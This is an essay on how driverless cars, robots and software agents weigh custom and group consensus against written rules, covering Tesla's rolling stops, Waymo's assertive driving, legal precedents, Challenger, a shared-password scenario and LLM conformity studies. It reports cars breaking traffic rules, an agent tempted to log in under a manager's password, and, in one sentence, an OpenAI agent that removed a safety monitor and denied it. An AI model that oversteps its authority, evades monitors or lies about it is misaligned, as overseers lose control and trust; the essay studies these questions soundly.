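Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable their "rolling stop" function. Tesla put the share with the defect at 100%. Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, though the two meetings suggest some pressure. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but NHTSA objected in *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

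Fifteen months without a known crash is weak evidence that the conditions worked, because only people testing the software had the function, and it operated only at quiet junctions, where crashes are rare anyway. The main danger of a rolling stop is hitting a cyclist the car has failed to detect, and "no cyclist detected" doesn't rule that out. A full stop gives the sensors more time to detect the cyclist.

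### Waymo's assertive cars

Waymo's cars were known for being too polite until 2025, when the company began changing how they drove to make them "confidently assertive", as Waymo's Chris Ludwick told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the service needed the change to grow in a city as busy as San Francisco. His colleague David Margines also argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect, the local news site SFist reported in June 2025. He said Waymo's data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

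Changing Lanes' commentary *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that if robotaxis always give way, pedestrians will learn to cross in front of them anywhere, cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers will double-park without worrying about the car behind. Each delay would be short, but together they could clog a city. This is a prediction, but it identifies a real drawback of always yielding.

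The reports of rule-breaking vary in quality. The best is from San Bruno, where two police officers watched a Waymo make a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it in September 2025. Bindley also describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling and another that startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. SFist mentions similar rolling starts at crosswalks, which are technically against the rules. One San Francisco resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. The company would not comment on particular incidents, but said its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That figure covers all their driving, so it cannot show what assertiveness contributed.

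These habits resemble those of human drivers, but neither company says its cars learned them by watching people. Tesla describes a function it designed, and Margines describes behaviours that Waymo's engineers were testing.

Ludwick's own example is easier to defend than the U-turn. A driver may not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either, so a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one rule or the other. Most people go around the truck when the way is clear, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Common practice helps to settle this conflict, and it's reasonable evidence of how the authorities expect drivers to settle it. In San Bruno there was no such conflict, because the car could have obeyed the sign forbidding the turn by driving on and turning somewhere else.

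### Who gets the ticket?

The San Bruno officers stopped the car and spoke to a Waymo operator through its loudspeaker, but they couldn't write a ticket because California law didn't let them cite a car without a driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer and tell the car's remote operator that it is coming, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Assembly Bill 1777 created this process, according to a Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald. Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, confirms that police can cite companies for moving violations when nobody is in the car.

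The notice rightly goes to the company, because a Waymo makes an illegal turn due to software that the whole fleet shares and only the company can change. A ticket, by contrast, gives one human driver a reason to stop more carefully. The DMV can also impose a stronger sanction, because it controls the permits. Potter reports that the agency imposed the freeway ban of November 2026 by adding a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit.

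### Should a car speed when everyone else does?

Landolfi and Dragan counted it as a benefit when their cohesive car sped up to join traffic that was over the limit. Margines's argument about predictability supports them, because a car at 65 mph among cars at 75 forces other drivers to brake and change lanes. David Solomon's influential 1964 study also supports them. He compared crashes with traffic speeds on American rural highways and found that drivers close to the average speed crashed less than slower or faster drivers.

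Later researchers doubted the finding about slow drivers, partly because cars that slow down to turn are often hit while turning. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), by Craig Kloeden and colleagues, found that on Adelaide roads with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. It found no extra risk for drivers below the limit. Crashes also get worse with speed, whatever the other cars are doing, because energy grows with the square of speed. A car at 75 mph carries a third more energy than the same car at 65.

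The law gives little support to matching the speed of surrounding traffic. Drivers who speed along with everyone else are still speeding, and the fact that others were doing it is a poor defence against a ticket. Keeping to the limit doesn't break a competing rule either. California forbids driving so slowly that one blocks traffic, but it exempts drivers who are slow in order to comply with the law, and it requires slower traffic to use the right-hand lane. This makes speeding different from the case of the delivery truck and the double yellow line.

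Liability is another reason for caution. A company that programs its cars to match the traffic is deciding in advance for thousands of cars, unlike a person who drifts up to 75 mph, which is a small private choice. After a crash, a lawyer could use the company's decision against it in court.

A fleet of driverless cars can also change the habit it follows. Suppose human drivers do 75 mph on a freeway with a limit of 65, and driverless cars make up 30% of the traffic. If the driverless cars keep to the limit, the average speed is 72 mph. If they match the human drivers, the average is 75, and the next driverless car to measure the traffic treats 75 as normal. If human drivers then go a little faster than the cars around them, traffic could keep speeding up with nothing to stop it.

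On balance, it is better to keep to the limit in the right-hand lane. The case for matching the speed of traffic is strongest on a road with no such lane, where traffic is far above the limit and a slow car would be an obstacle. Even there, a company could ask the authorities to raise the limit or grant an exception, so that someone with the power to change the rule would decide.

### Two tugs without radios

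Courts have long had to decide how much a common practice excuses. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply receivers.

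Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that a trade's usual practice is, in most cases, what a careful person would do. But a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and it cannot set its own standard. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He also doubted that a custom existed at all, since some tugs had receivers and some did not.

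Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find that everyone was careless. An AI can treat custom in much the same way. If every porter in a hospital takes heavy trolleys down a steep ramp, the ramp is probably safe enough. But a robot that calculates its brakes won't hold on the slope should not go down just because the porters do.

No statute had required the tugs to carry radios. Custom is a weaker defence when a statute does apply, because many American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety law as negligence in itself. If a company's car rolled through a stop sign and hit someone, showing that other local drivers do the same would help the company little.

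An AI should treat customs that are stricter than the written rule differently from customs that are laxer. Suppose a hospital's policy requires one nurse to check a dose, and the nurses on a ward always have a second nurse check it too. A robot that waits for the second check loses a minute if the custom is pointless. If the nurses instead skipped the required check, a robot that copied them could deliver the wrong drug.

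### How a standard slips

Even experts who write their own safety rules can come to ignore them. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with rubber rings sealing the joints. The joints were designed so that hot gas would never damage the rings, but after an early flight engineers found that it had eroded one. They analysed the damage, decided that a margin of safety remained, and approved more flights. When worse erosion appeared, they compared it with the erosion they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed, and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

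Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group departs from its own standard, nothing bad follows, and the group then judges the next departure against the new standard. She found that the people involved in the Challenger launch decision had largely followed NASA's procedures at each step and believed the risk was acceptable. Someone who joined the team in 1985 and did what careful colleagues did would have learned their mistaken view of the risk as well as their careful habits.

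The safe flights were weak evidence for the decisions they had seemed to justify. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the disaster, heard estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 flights before Challenger's last. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

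An AI that arrives after a standard has eroded sees the current practice but not the standard it replaced. A warehouse robot might find that staff always prop open a fire door. Nobody objects and there has been no fire, but a hundred uneventful days are about what we would expect whether the door doesn't matter or fires are just rare. To tell the two apart, the robot needs the written rule and the reason for it. It should also avoid using its own past shortcuts as the baseline, which was NASA's mistake.

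### A password that everyone shares

Software agents, which use a computer on someone's behalf, face the same problem in offices. Suppose an agent in an accounts department has to pay a supplier by five o'clock. The payment system requires a manager's approval, and the manager is on a train. The agent learns from the team's chat that all ten staff use the manager's password when the manager is unavailable.

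The agent can be sure that the team shares a password without knowing whether the company permits it. Staff approval doesn't show that the company permits it either, even if the staff would be annoyed by a colleague who held up a payment over it. Perhaps nine teams in ten would share a password if the company allowed it, and perhaps six in ten would do so for convenience if it did not. If the agent starts with a 5% probability that sharing is permitted, the team's habit raises that to about 7%. Ten people sharing the password is hardly stronger evidence than one person doing so, since they probably all got it from the same colleague. The lack of rebukes is also weak evidence if the security department has never seen the chat.

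The staff also cannot give the agent a permission they do not have. The company presumably wanted a second person to look at each payment, and an agent that logs in as the manager removes that check. It also falsifies the record, because the log will show that the manager approved a payment she never saw. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, investigators will start with the wrong person.

The agent should prepare the payment, leave it unapproved and tell the person it works for that it needs the manager's approval. It can offer to send her a request that she can answer from the train. If the problem keeps coming up, it can suggest that the company name a deputy or give the agent an account with limits. If the manager herself tells the agent to use her password, the agent should still ask her to approve the payment from her own account. She can probably authorise the payment, but she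 may have no authority to let anyone else act under her name.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance that bears on such cases. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision adds a default of following relevant social norms, and OpenAI treats attention to social and professional norms as part of acting with care (summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). An OpenAI model in the accounts department should therefore pay attention to how the office works.

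Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a preference that the model has inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). If the company has told the agent to use only its own login, the staff's habit does not permit it to use another. When the stakes are high or the situation is unclear, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks first when a supplier's bank details have changed.

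Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a new provision against getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action, which would also stop the agent from asking a colleague to type in the password. He notes that the stated purpose of the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of applicable law. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The shared password is a difficult case because the user's wishes, the office's custom and the approaching deadline all favour the shortcut.

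An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required an agent to stay within a scope agreed with the user, even when going beyond it looked likely to help that user. If the agent needed a wider scope, it had to ask.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to meet standards that a user would expect without stating them, such as continuing to write in a project's existing programming language. At work, Claude should consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position. Such a person follows relevant laws and procedures, does only what they are authorised to do, and handles access responsibly. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, which it may need to check. The same reasoning applies when a colleague says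 that the manager doesn't mind.

OpenAI relies more on ranked rules and Anthropic more on character and judgement, but they would probably agree on the shared password. Their models may not comply, however. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

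### When an emergency justifies breaking a rule

Some situations justify breaking a rule that is valid, known and still in force. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a New York case, a car hit a brother and sister from behind as they walked along a highway. A statute required pedestrians to walk facing the traffic, but that evening traffic was very heavy on the other side of the road and light on the side they chose. The court held that breaking the statute did not in itself make them negligent, because the statute was meant to keep pedestrians safe and obeying it would have put them in greater danger.

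The court also gave some weight to custom, because people had long made an exception to the general rule when traffic was heavier on one side. Custom could help in that case because it served the rule's purpose, unlike the practice of rolling through a stop sign to save four seconds.

The calculation for emergencies can include the rule. Let p be the probability of danger, A the cost of the action itself, B the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and R the harm done by breaking the rule for nothing, such as surprising other drivers who rely on it. R counts only when there is no danger, assuming that the rule would give way to a real one. Breaking the rule is then worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, when

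p × B > A + (1 − p) × R

which is the same as

p > (A + R) / (B + R)

Take a hidden hazard that would do 21 units of harm, and an action that costs 1 unit and prevents all of it.

| Harm of breaking the rule for nothing | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no rule against it) | 5% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 61% |

If three drivers ahead have swerved and there is a one in ten chance that two of them copied, a hazard is 41% likely, which justifies breaking the rule in the second row. If those two certainly copied, the probability is 8%, which justifies only an action that breaks no rule. If the car could avoid the hazard equally well by stopping in its lane, with the same loss of 1 unit, it should do that instead of breaking a rule. Similarly, a defendant who pleads necessity in criminal law usually has to show that there was no reasonable legal alternative.

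People breaking a rule can be evidence of an emergency, but only if they normally keep it. Suppose one driver in 200 uses the shoulder of a freeway on an ordinary day, and one in two does so when something is blocking the lanes. Seeing a driver on the shoulder then multiplies the odds that the lanes are blocked by 100. If half of all drivers roll through a certain stop sign every day, and slightly more would do so to escape a danger, another rolling stop is almost no evidence of danger. An AI therefore needs to know how often people usually break a rule before it can treat a violation as evidence of an emergency.

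Some rules exist for emergencies, and an AI should be very reluctant to make exceptions to them. The order to wait on Interstate 280 was such a rule, so the debris did not justify ignoring it. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should make way for an ambulance while complying with all traffic signs. If the cars ahead edge through a red light to let an ambulance pass, a driverless car should look for another way to clear the lane. The car may go through if a police officer waves it on, because the officer has the authority to suspend the signal.

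A justified exception should be as small and as short as the danger allows. A robot that enters a closed corridor to get out of the way of an evacuation has no reason to use the corridor the next day. It should also tell its operator what it did and why, so that a person can decide whether the rule needs changing. An exception that nobody reviews may start the kind of drift that Vaughan described.

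For software agents the exception has to be narrower still, because anyone can type that something is urgent. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a claim that thousands of people will die should not change how a model interprets higher-level rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which is older than the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to be sceptical when another agent appeals to urgency or special authority. But it also wants Claude to direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed Claude has restricted it to other topics. That exception is easy to justify because, if the emergency is false, Claude has only given someone a telephone number.

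## How do language models respond when a group agrees?

When everyone around a language model agrees, it may not follow its developers' guidance on how to weigh an office custom or an urgent appeal. Researchers usually test this by showing a model the answers of other models or unnamed participants, then checking whether it changes its own.

### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

The largest of these experiments, from October 2026, adapts the 2006 Music Lab study, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited people to sample and download 48 unfamiliar songs online. Some participants couldn't see other people's choices. The rest entered one of several separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. When participants could see these counts, songs that gained an early lead by chance stayed popular, and different songs became hits in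 different worlds.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents. Each population used one of 13 models, and the researchers gave every agent an invented background and taste in music. An agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In the independent world, it saw no recommendation counts. Under weak influence, it saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Under strong influence, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

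To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues calculated how far the recommendations in each world diverged from those in the independent world:

divergence = the sum, over all songs, of p × log(p/q)

where p is a song's share of the recommendations in the world with counts and q is its share in the independent world. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently, a split of 80 to 20 gives a divergence of 0.19 and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.37. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, diverged less than the others. Under strong influence GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far.

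Divergence isn't necessarily a mistake, because other listeners' recommendations are some evidence of quality. But different songs won in different groups, so the counts did not mainly reflect quality. When agents chose independently, a song's share hardly varied between groups. When they saw counts, it varied far more, and the models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal among agents who chose independently did.

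In 15 of 16 human worlds, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the average change under strong influence was about zero.

One cause may be that agents could recommend only the songs they had picked, so they might never read a good song with a low count. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell. A robot that looked for danger only where people were already looking would have a similar problem.

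The comparison with people is rough because the Music Lab participants listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and an AI should discount agreement among copies more than any other kind.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Most other experiments are based on one that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. He asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but seven to nine people working with Asch spoke first, and on certain trials they all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with them on about 32% of those trials. When one of the people working with Asch gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

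Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on eight sets of exam and logic questions and on a text version of Asch's task, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation that listed the same wrong answer from seven participants. The models adopted the group's answer 13.3% of the time, less than half as often as Asch's participants.

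That doesn't show that models have better judgement than people, because Asch's participants had to contradict a group face to face. Deutsch and Gerard later found that people made fewer errors when they answered anonymously. A model that reads seven lines of text has no audience, so the fairest comparison would be with people who answer in private. The average also obscures the result for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

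Soffer and colleagues then told the models which group they and the seven participants belonged to. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

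The models followed a majority from their own colour about four times as often as one from the other colour, even though colour had no bearing on who was likely to be right. They followed human majorities about as often as unlabelled ones (11.8% versus 13.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

Asch's participants resisted the group far more when they had an ally who gave the right answer, but the models did not. An ally from the same group as the majority made no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. This effect was smallest when the two groups were AI assistants and humans. Even so, a person who correctly objected to several AI systems might make another AI more likely to agree with them.

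Unverified credentials also affected conformity, which rose to 19.6% when the majority was described as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when it was described as lacking that credential. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity without any labels fell to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group membership disappeared.

### Trust, doubt and confidence

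An agent that has met a group before can also consider the group's record. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) includes such records in BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions. Six other agents answer each question before the model does. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model gets right alone but wrong after seeing the group's answers. The table gives the average for five large models.

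| What the six agents do | Conformity rate |
|---|---|
| Give a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds | 23.5% |
| Answer earlier questions correctly, then this one wrongly ("Trust") | 31.3% |
| Answer earlier questions wrongly, then this one correctly ("Doubt") | 47.2% |

"Conformity" is an odd name for the last row, where the group gives the right answer and the model abandons it. A group's past mistakes are a good reason to give its agreement little weight, but not to drop an answer the model reached on its own. The model's behaviour in the Trust row is harder to criticise, because agreement among six agents who have been right every time is good evidence, and a sensible person might follow them too.

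Weng and colleagues also calculated an independence rate, the share of questions a model gets right alone and still gets right under both Trust and Doubt. Qwen2-72B had the highest rate, 57.6%, while the smallest model in the same series, with 7 billion parameters, scored 19.6%. A high independence rate is desirable if the model has checked the answer itself, but a model could also score well by ignoring everyone's record.

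Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, studied why models switch answers. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to each possible answer, then showed it one peer's answer. The model switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer the model had thought least likely. Switching was most common when the model had little confidence in its own answer and relatively high confidence in the peer's. Cho and colleagues call the model's confidence in the peer's answer "perceived confidence", although it measures how plausible the model found that answer, not how sure the peer seemed.

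This pattern is broadly consistent with Bayes' rule. If a model gives answer A a probability of 45% and answer B 40%, it should switch to B after a peer chooses B if the peer was more than 1.13 times as likely to do so if B is correct than if A is. If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, that ratio would have to exceed 18.

The effect of format is harder to justify. Cho and colleagues presented several peers' answers as counts, percentages, lists of names or separate statements. With counts and percentages, models seldom changed their answers when most peers agreed with them and often did when most disagreed. With names or separate statements, they resisted changing more once at least three peers agreed with them. Models changed their answers most when peers gave reasons, and also did so more when the disagreeing peers came first.

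An AI that watches people could be just as sensitive to wording. If a camera system sends its observations to a language model as text, the model might respond differently to "Five of eight people have left" than to a separate line about each person, even though both show how many left.

Newer models may do better on all of these tests. BenchForm used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 series. Soffer and colleagues published in September 2026 but used Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen2.5. The song experiment included more recent models, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of these models now have successors. In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general index of ability herded less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between score and divergence under strong influence.

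### When is changing an answer a mistake?

A model that abandons a right answer makes an error, but its reasoning may have been sound. Suppose a question has four options, and a model that is right 99% of the time on such questions chooses A. Seven peers choose B. Each peer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

If the seven peers answered independently, each vote for B favours B over A by a factor of 7 (0.7/0.1), and all seven together favour it by a factor of 7^7, or about 820,000. The model's own answer favours A by a factor of only about 300, so the model should switch to B. If six of the peers copied the first, the seven votes together favour B by a factor of only 7, and A is still more than 97% likely. An experimenter who has scripted all seven peers to be wrong will count a switch to B as harmful conformity in either case.

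A fair test has to include groups that are right, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score against wrong majorities but would also keep its wrong answers when the group was right.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured resistance and receptivity in 23 models. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it adopts a right answer from its peers after getting the question wrong alone.

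| Type of question | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exam knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Difficult science (GPQA) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Factual recall without options (SimpleQA) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

The models relied on their peers most where they knew least, which is reasonable. Across the 57 exam subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. A model's size did not predict its conformity. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even among exam answers that models had kept when one peer was wrong, 14.7% changed when four peers disagreed.

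The effect of a group's answers on a model's accuracy depends on how often the group is right. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 exam questions right alone and has the resistance and receptivity in the first row of the table. If its peers are always right, it corrects about 15 of its 25 mistakes. If they are always wrong, it loses about 19 of its 75 right answers. If the group's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model was right, the model's score improves only when the group is right more than about 56% of the time.

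Hussain and Nielbo also found that peers who stated an answer with great certainty persuaded models less than peers who just stated it, while peers who gave a one-line reason persuaded them slightly more. They tested ways to reduce harmful conformity, but most made models less willing to accept correct answers.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four smaller models, each with six peers. The table shows how differently the models behaved.

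| Model | Abandoned a right answer when all six peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all six peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Neither Gemma nor Qwen distinguished good evidence from bad. Gemma ignored nearly every correction, though it would look like the best of the four models by far on a test with only wrong majorities. Qwen followed the group almost regardless of what the group said.

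Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a split group, an entirely wrong group raised harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while an entirely right group raised helpful ones by only 19. They note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so seeing only the letter its peers chose may not be enough to help. On exam questions, however, the larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested accepted corrections more often than they gave up right answers.

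### Silence about an unpopular rule

Groups can also publicly agree on a rule that most members privately reject. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether groups of language models do this. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a norm as a group, such as working in the office five days a week. Before the discussion, YS told 16 of them that they privately opposed the norm and wanted to fit in, and told the other four that they supported it.

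Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents' public statements were supportive or neutral. Without the instruction to fit in or the suggestion that most others supported the norm, the range was still 52% to 92%. These figures may overstate hypocrisy, because noncommittal statements counted as conforming.

It made no significant difference whether the norm was a weak signal from colleagues or an order from leadership, although an AI at work needs to treat these differently.

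YS then added a speaker who openly criticised the norm and asked whether anyone else felt the same. This produced a large rise in open opposition in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. Among people, this kind of false agreement can collapse quickly once somebody reveals it. An AI that consulted a group of other models about a workplace rule could therefore mistake their silence for approval, and one dissenter might not correct that mistake.

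### Emergencies and norms in pictures

These experiments use only text, but a robot has to recognise an emergency or a norm from what it sees. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do part of this.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) showed 17 vision-language models 100 pairs of synthetic images and asked whether each scene was dangerous or safe. In one pair, a person needs resuscitation in the first image and a class practises on a mannequin in the second. The models recognised between 70% and 100% of the emergencies, but called between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 called the same seven safe scenes dangerous. When the models were wrong, they usually identified the objects correctly but misjudged what the scene meant. Four of the models showed the same bias towards seeing danger on 25 pairs of real photographs.

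GPT-4o recognised 98% of the emergencies, but only 64.5% of the scenes it called dangerous were emergencies. It must therefore have raised a false alarm on about 54 of the 100 safe scenes. (The paper's text gives 38%, which doesn't fit these figures.) This means it was only 1.8 times as likely to call an emergency dangerous as a safe scene (a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.54). The ratio would be higher in ordinary surroundings, because Choi and colleagues chose safe scenes that looked like emergencies. When they told models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, false alarms fell but misses rose.

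More recent tests have found that models report too many problems in some settings and too few in others. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about construction workers being struck by vehicles or objects, cites a benchmark on which general models reported more rule violations than experts did. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which uses videos of household hazards, found that models often overlooked the relevant objects when the risk was minor, with an omission rate of 48.0% for GPT-5.1. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), models rarely recognised a situation that was already unsafe, but several gave a warning before a large share of the unsafe events. An early warning could be more useful to a robot because it leaves time to act.

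A robot could also recognise an emergency and still get in the way. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) showed three models that directly control robots videos of hazards developing and causing harm. The models' internal activity changed as the harm approached, although much of the change reflected movement in the picture. Their most common first response was to move towards the danger.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the main visual benchmark for norms. It has 1,853 questions about short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The model must choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with staying safe. The right choice is to reach dry ground first.

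The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both parts right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. More than 70% of the errors that Rezaei and colleagues examined came from mistakes in reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all replaced the models tested, so the gap may have narrowed. The questions ask what to do in a given scene, which a model can often answer from general knowledge of manners. They don't test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule from what several people do.

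### What the tests leave out

In nearly all the conformity experiments, the peers state answers, mostly to factual questions. A scripted peer spends no time and takes no risk by stating an answer, so these studies don't show whether models give more weight to actions that take time or carry a risk.

The prompts also seldom show how the peers reached their answers, so a model that sees seven peers choose the same letter cannot tell how many of them copied it. In the song experiment, the agents did copy one another, but they saw only totals.

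Factual questions also don't test how models respond to rules. Most earlier studies test only informational conformity, as *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out, because they ask questions whose correct answers don't depend on what the group expects.

A model that contradicts seven scripted peers faces no penalty, unlike a person who breaks a rule and may be rebuked. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the models in these experiments don't belong to a community that could maintain a norm, because none of them can affect what another gains or loses by conforming. Groups in which agents can reward or punish disagreement would come closer to being such a community. NormGym has such penalties, but its community consists of simulated agents, not people.

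Finally, most of the tests require a single answer, whereas a robot that sees people hurry out of a building could also slow down or ask someone what is happening. None of these experiments tests whether a model responds differently to the same five people leaving a room when all of them could see smoke than when only the first could.

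## How could an AI be trained and tested to follow only good evidence?

An AI trained only with well-informed groups has no reason to learn the difference between five people who can all see smoke and four people following a fifth. Researchers ran into this problem with simulated agents, which had to learn to rely on other agents before they could learn when not to.

### Learning to use an expert

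*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that bring reward. Each agent moved around a grid with three goal tiles that looked the same. It earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and 1 for each later tile in the right order, and lost 1.5 for a tile out of order. It could learn the order by trial and error or by watching an expert on the same grid.

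Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even when the expert was there. Every agent learned to stop after the first tile and keep its single point. The cause lies in the learning rule, which in simplified form is

change to the agent = the sum, over all steps, of (the change that would make that step's action more likely × the reward that followed)

If a novice watches an expert unlock a door but gets no reward in that round, every term in the sum is zero, so the novice learns nothing from watching.

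Ndousse and colleagues solved this by giving the agents a second task, predicting what they would see next. An agent learns from wrong predictions even when it gets no reward, and it can predict well only if it anticipates the expert's moves. Most agents trained this way eventually scored higher than the expert. They waited while the expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert once the correct order was clear.

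Two features of the simulation made this easier. Mistakes carried a heavy penalty, and when Ndousse and colleagues removed it, the agents did not learn to rely on others. Each agent also turned from red to blue as it earned points, so a novice could see who was doing well, whereas people in a corridor have no such marker.

The agents then came to depend on the experts. After about 500,000 rounds of training, the agent the researchers examined followed experts when they were present and hardly explored when it was alone, so its solo score fell. The researchers then changed the same agent's training so that experts were present in only 25% of rounds. It could still use experts, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone. The result is promising, but it comes from a single agent.

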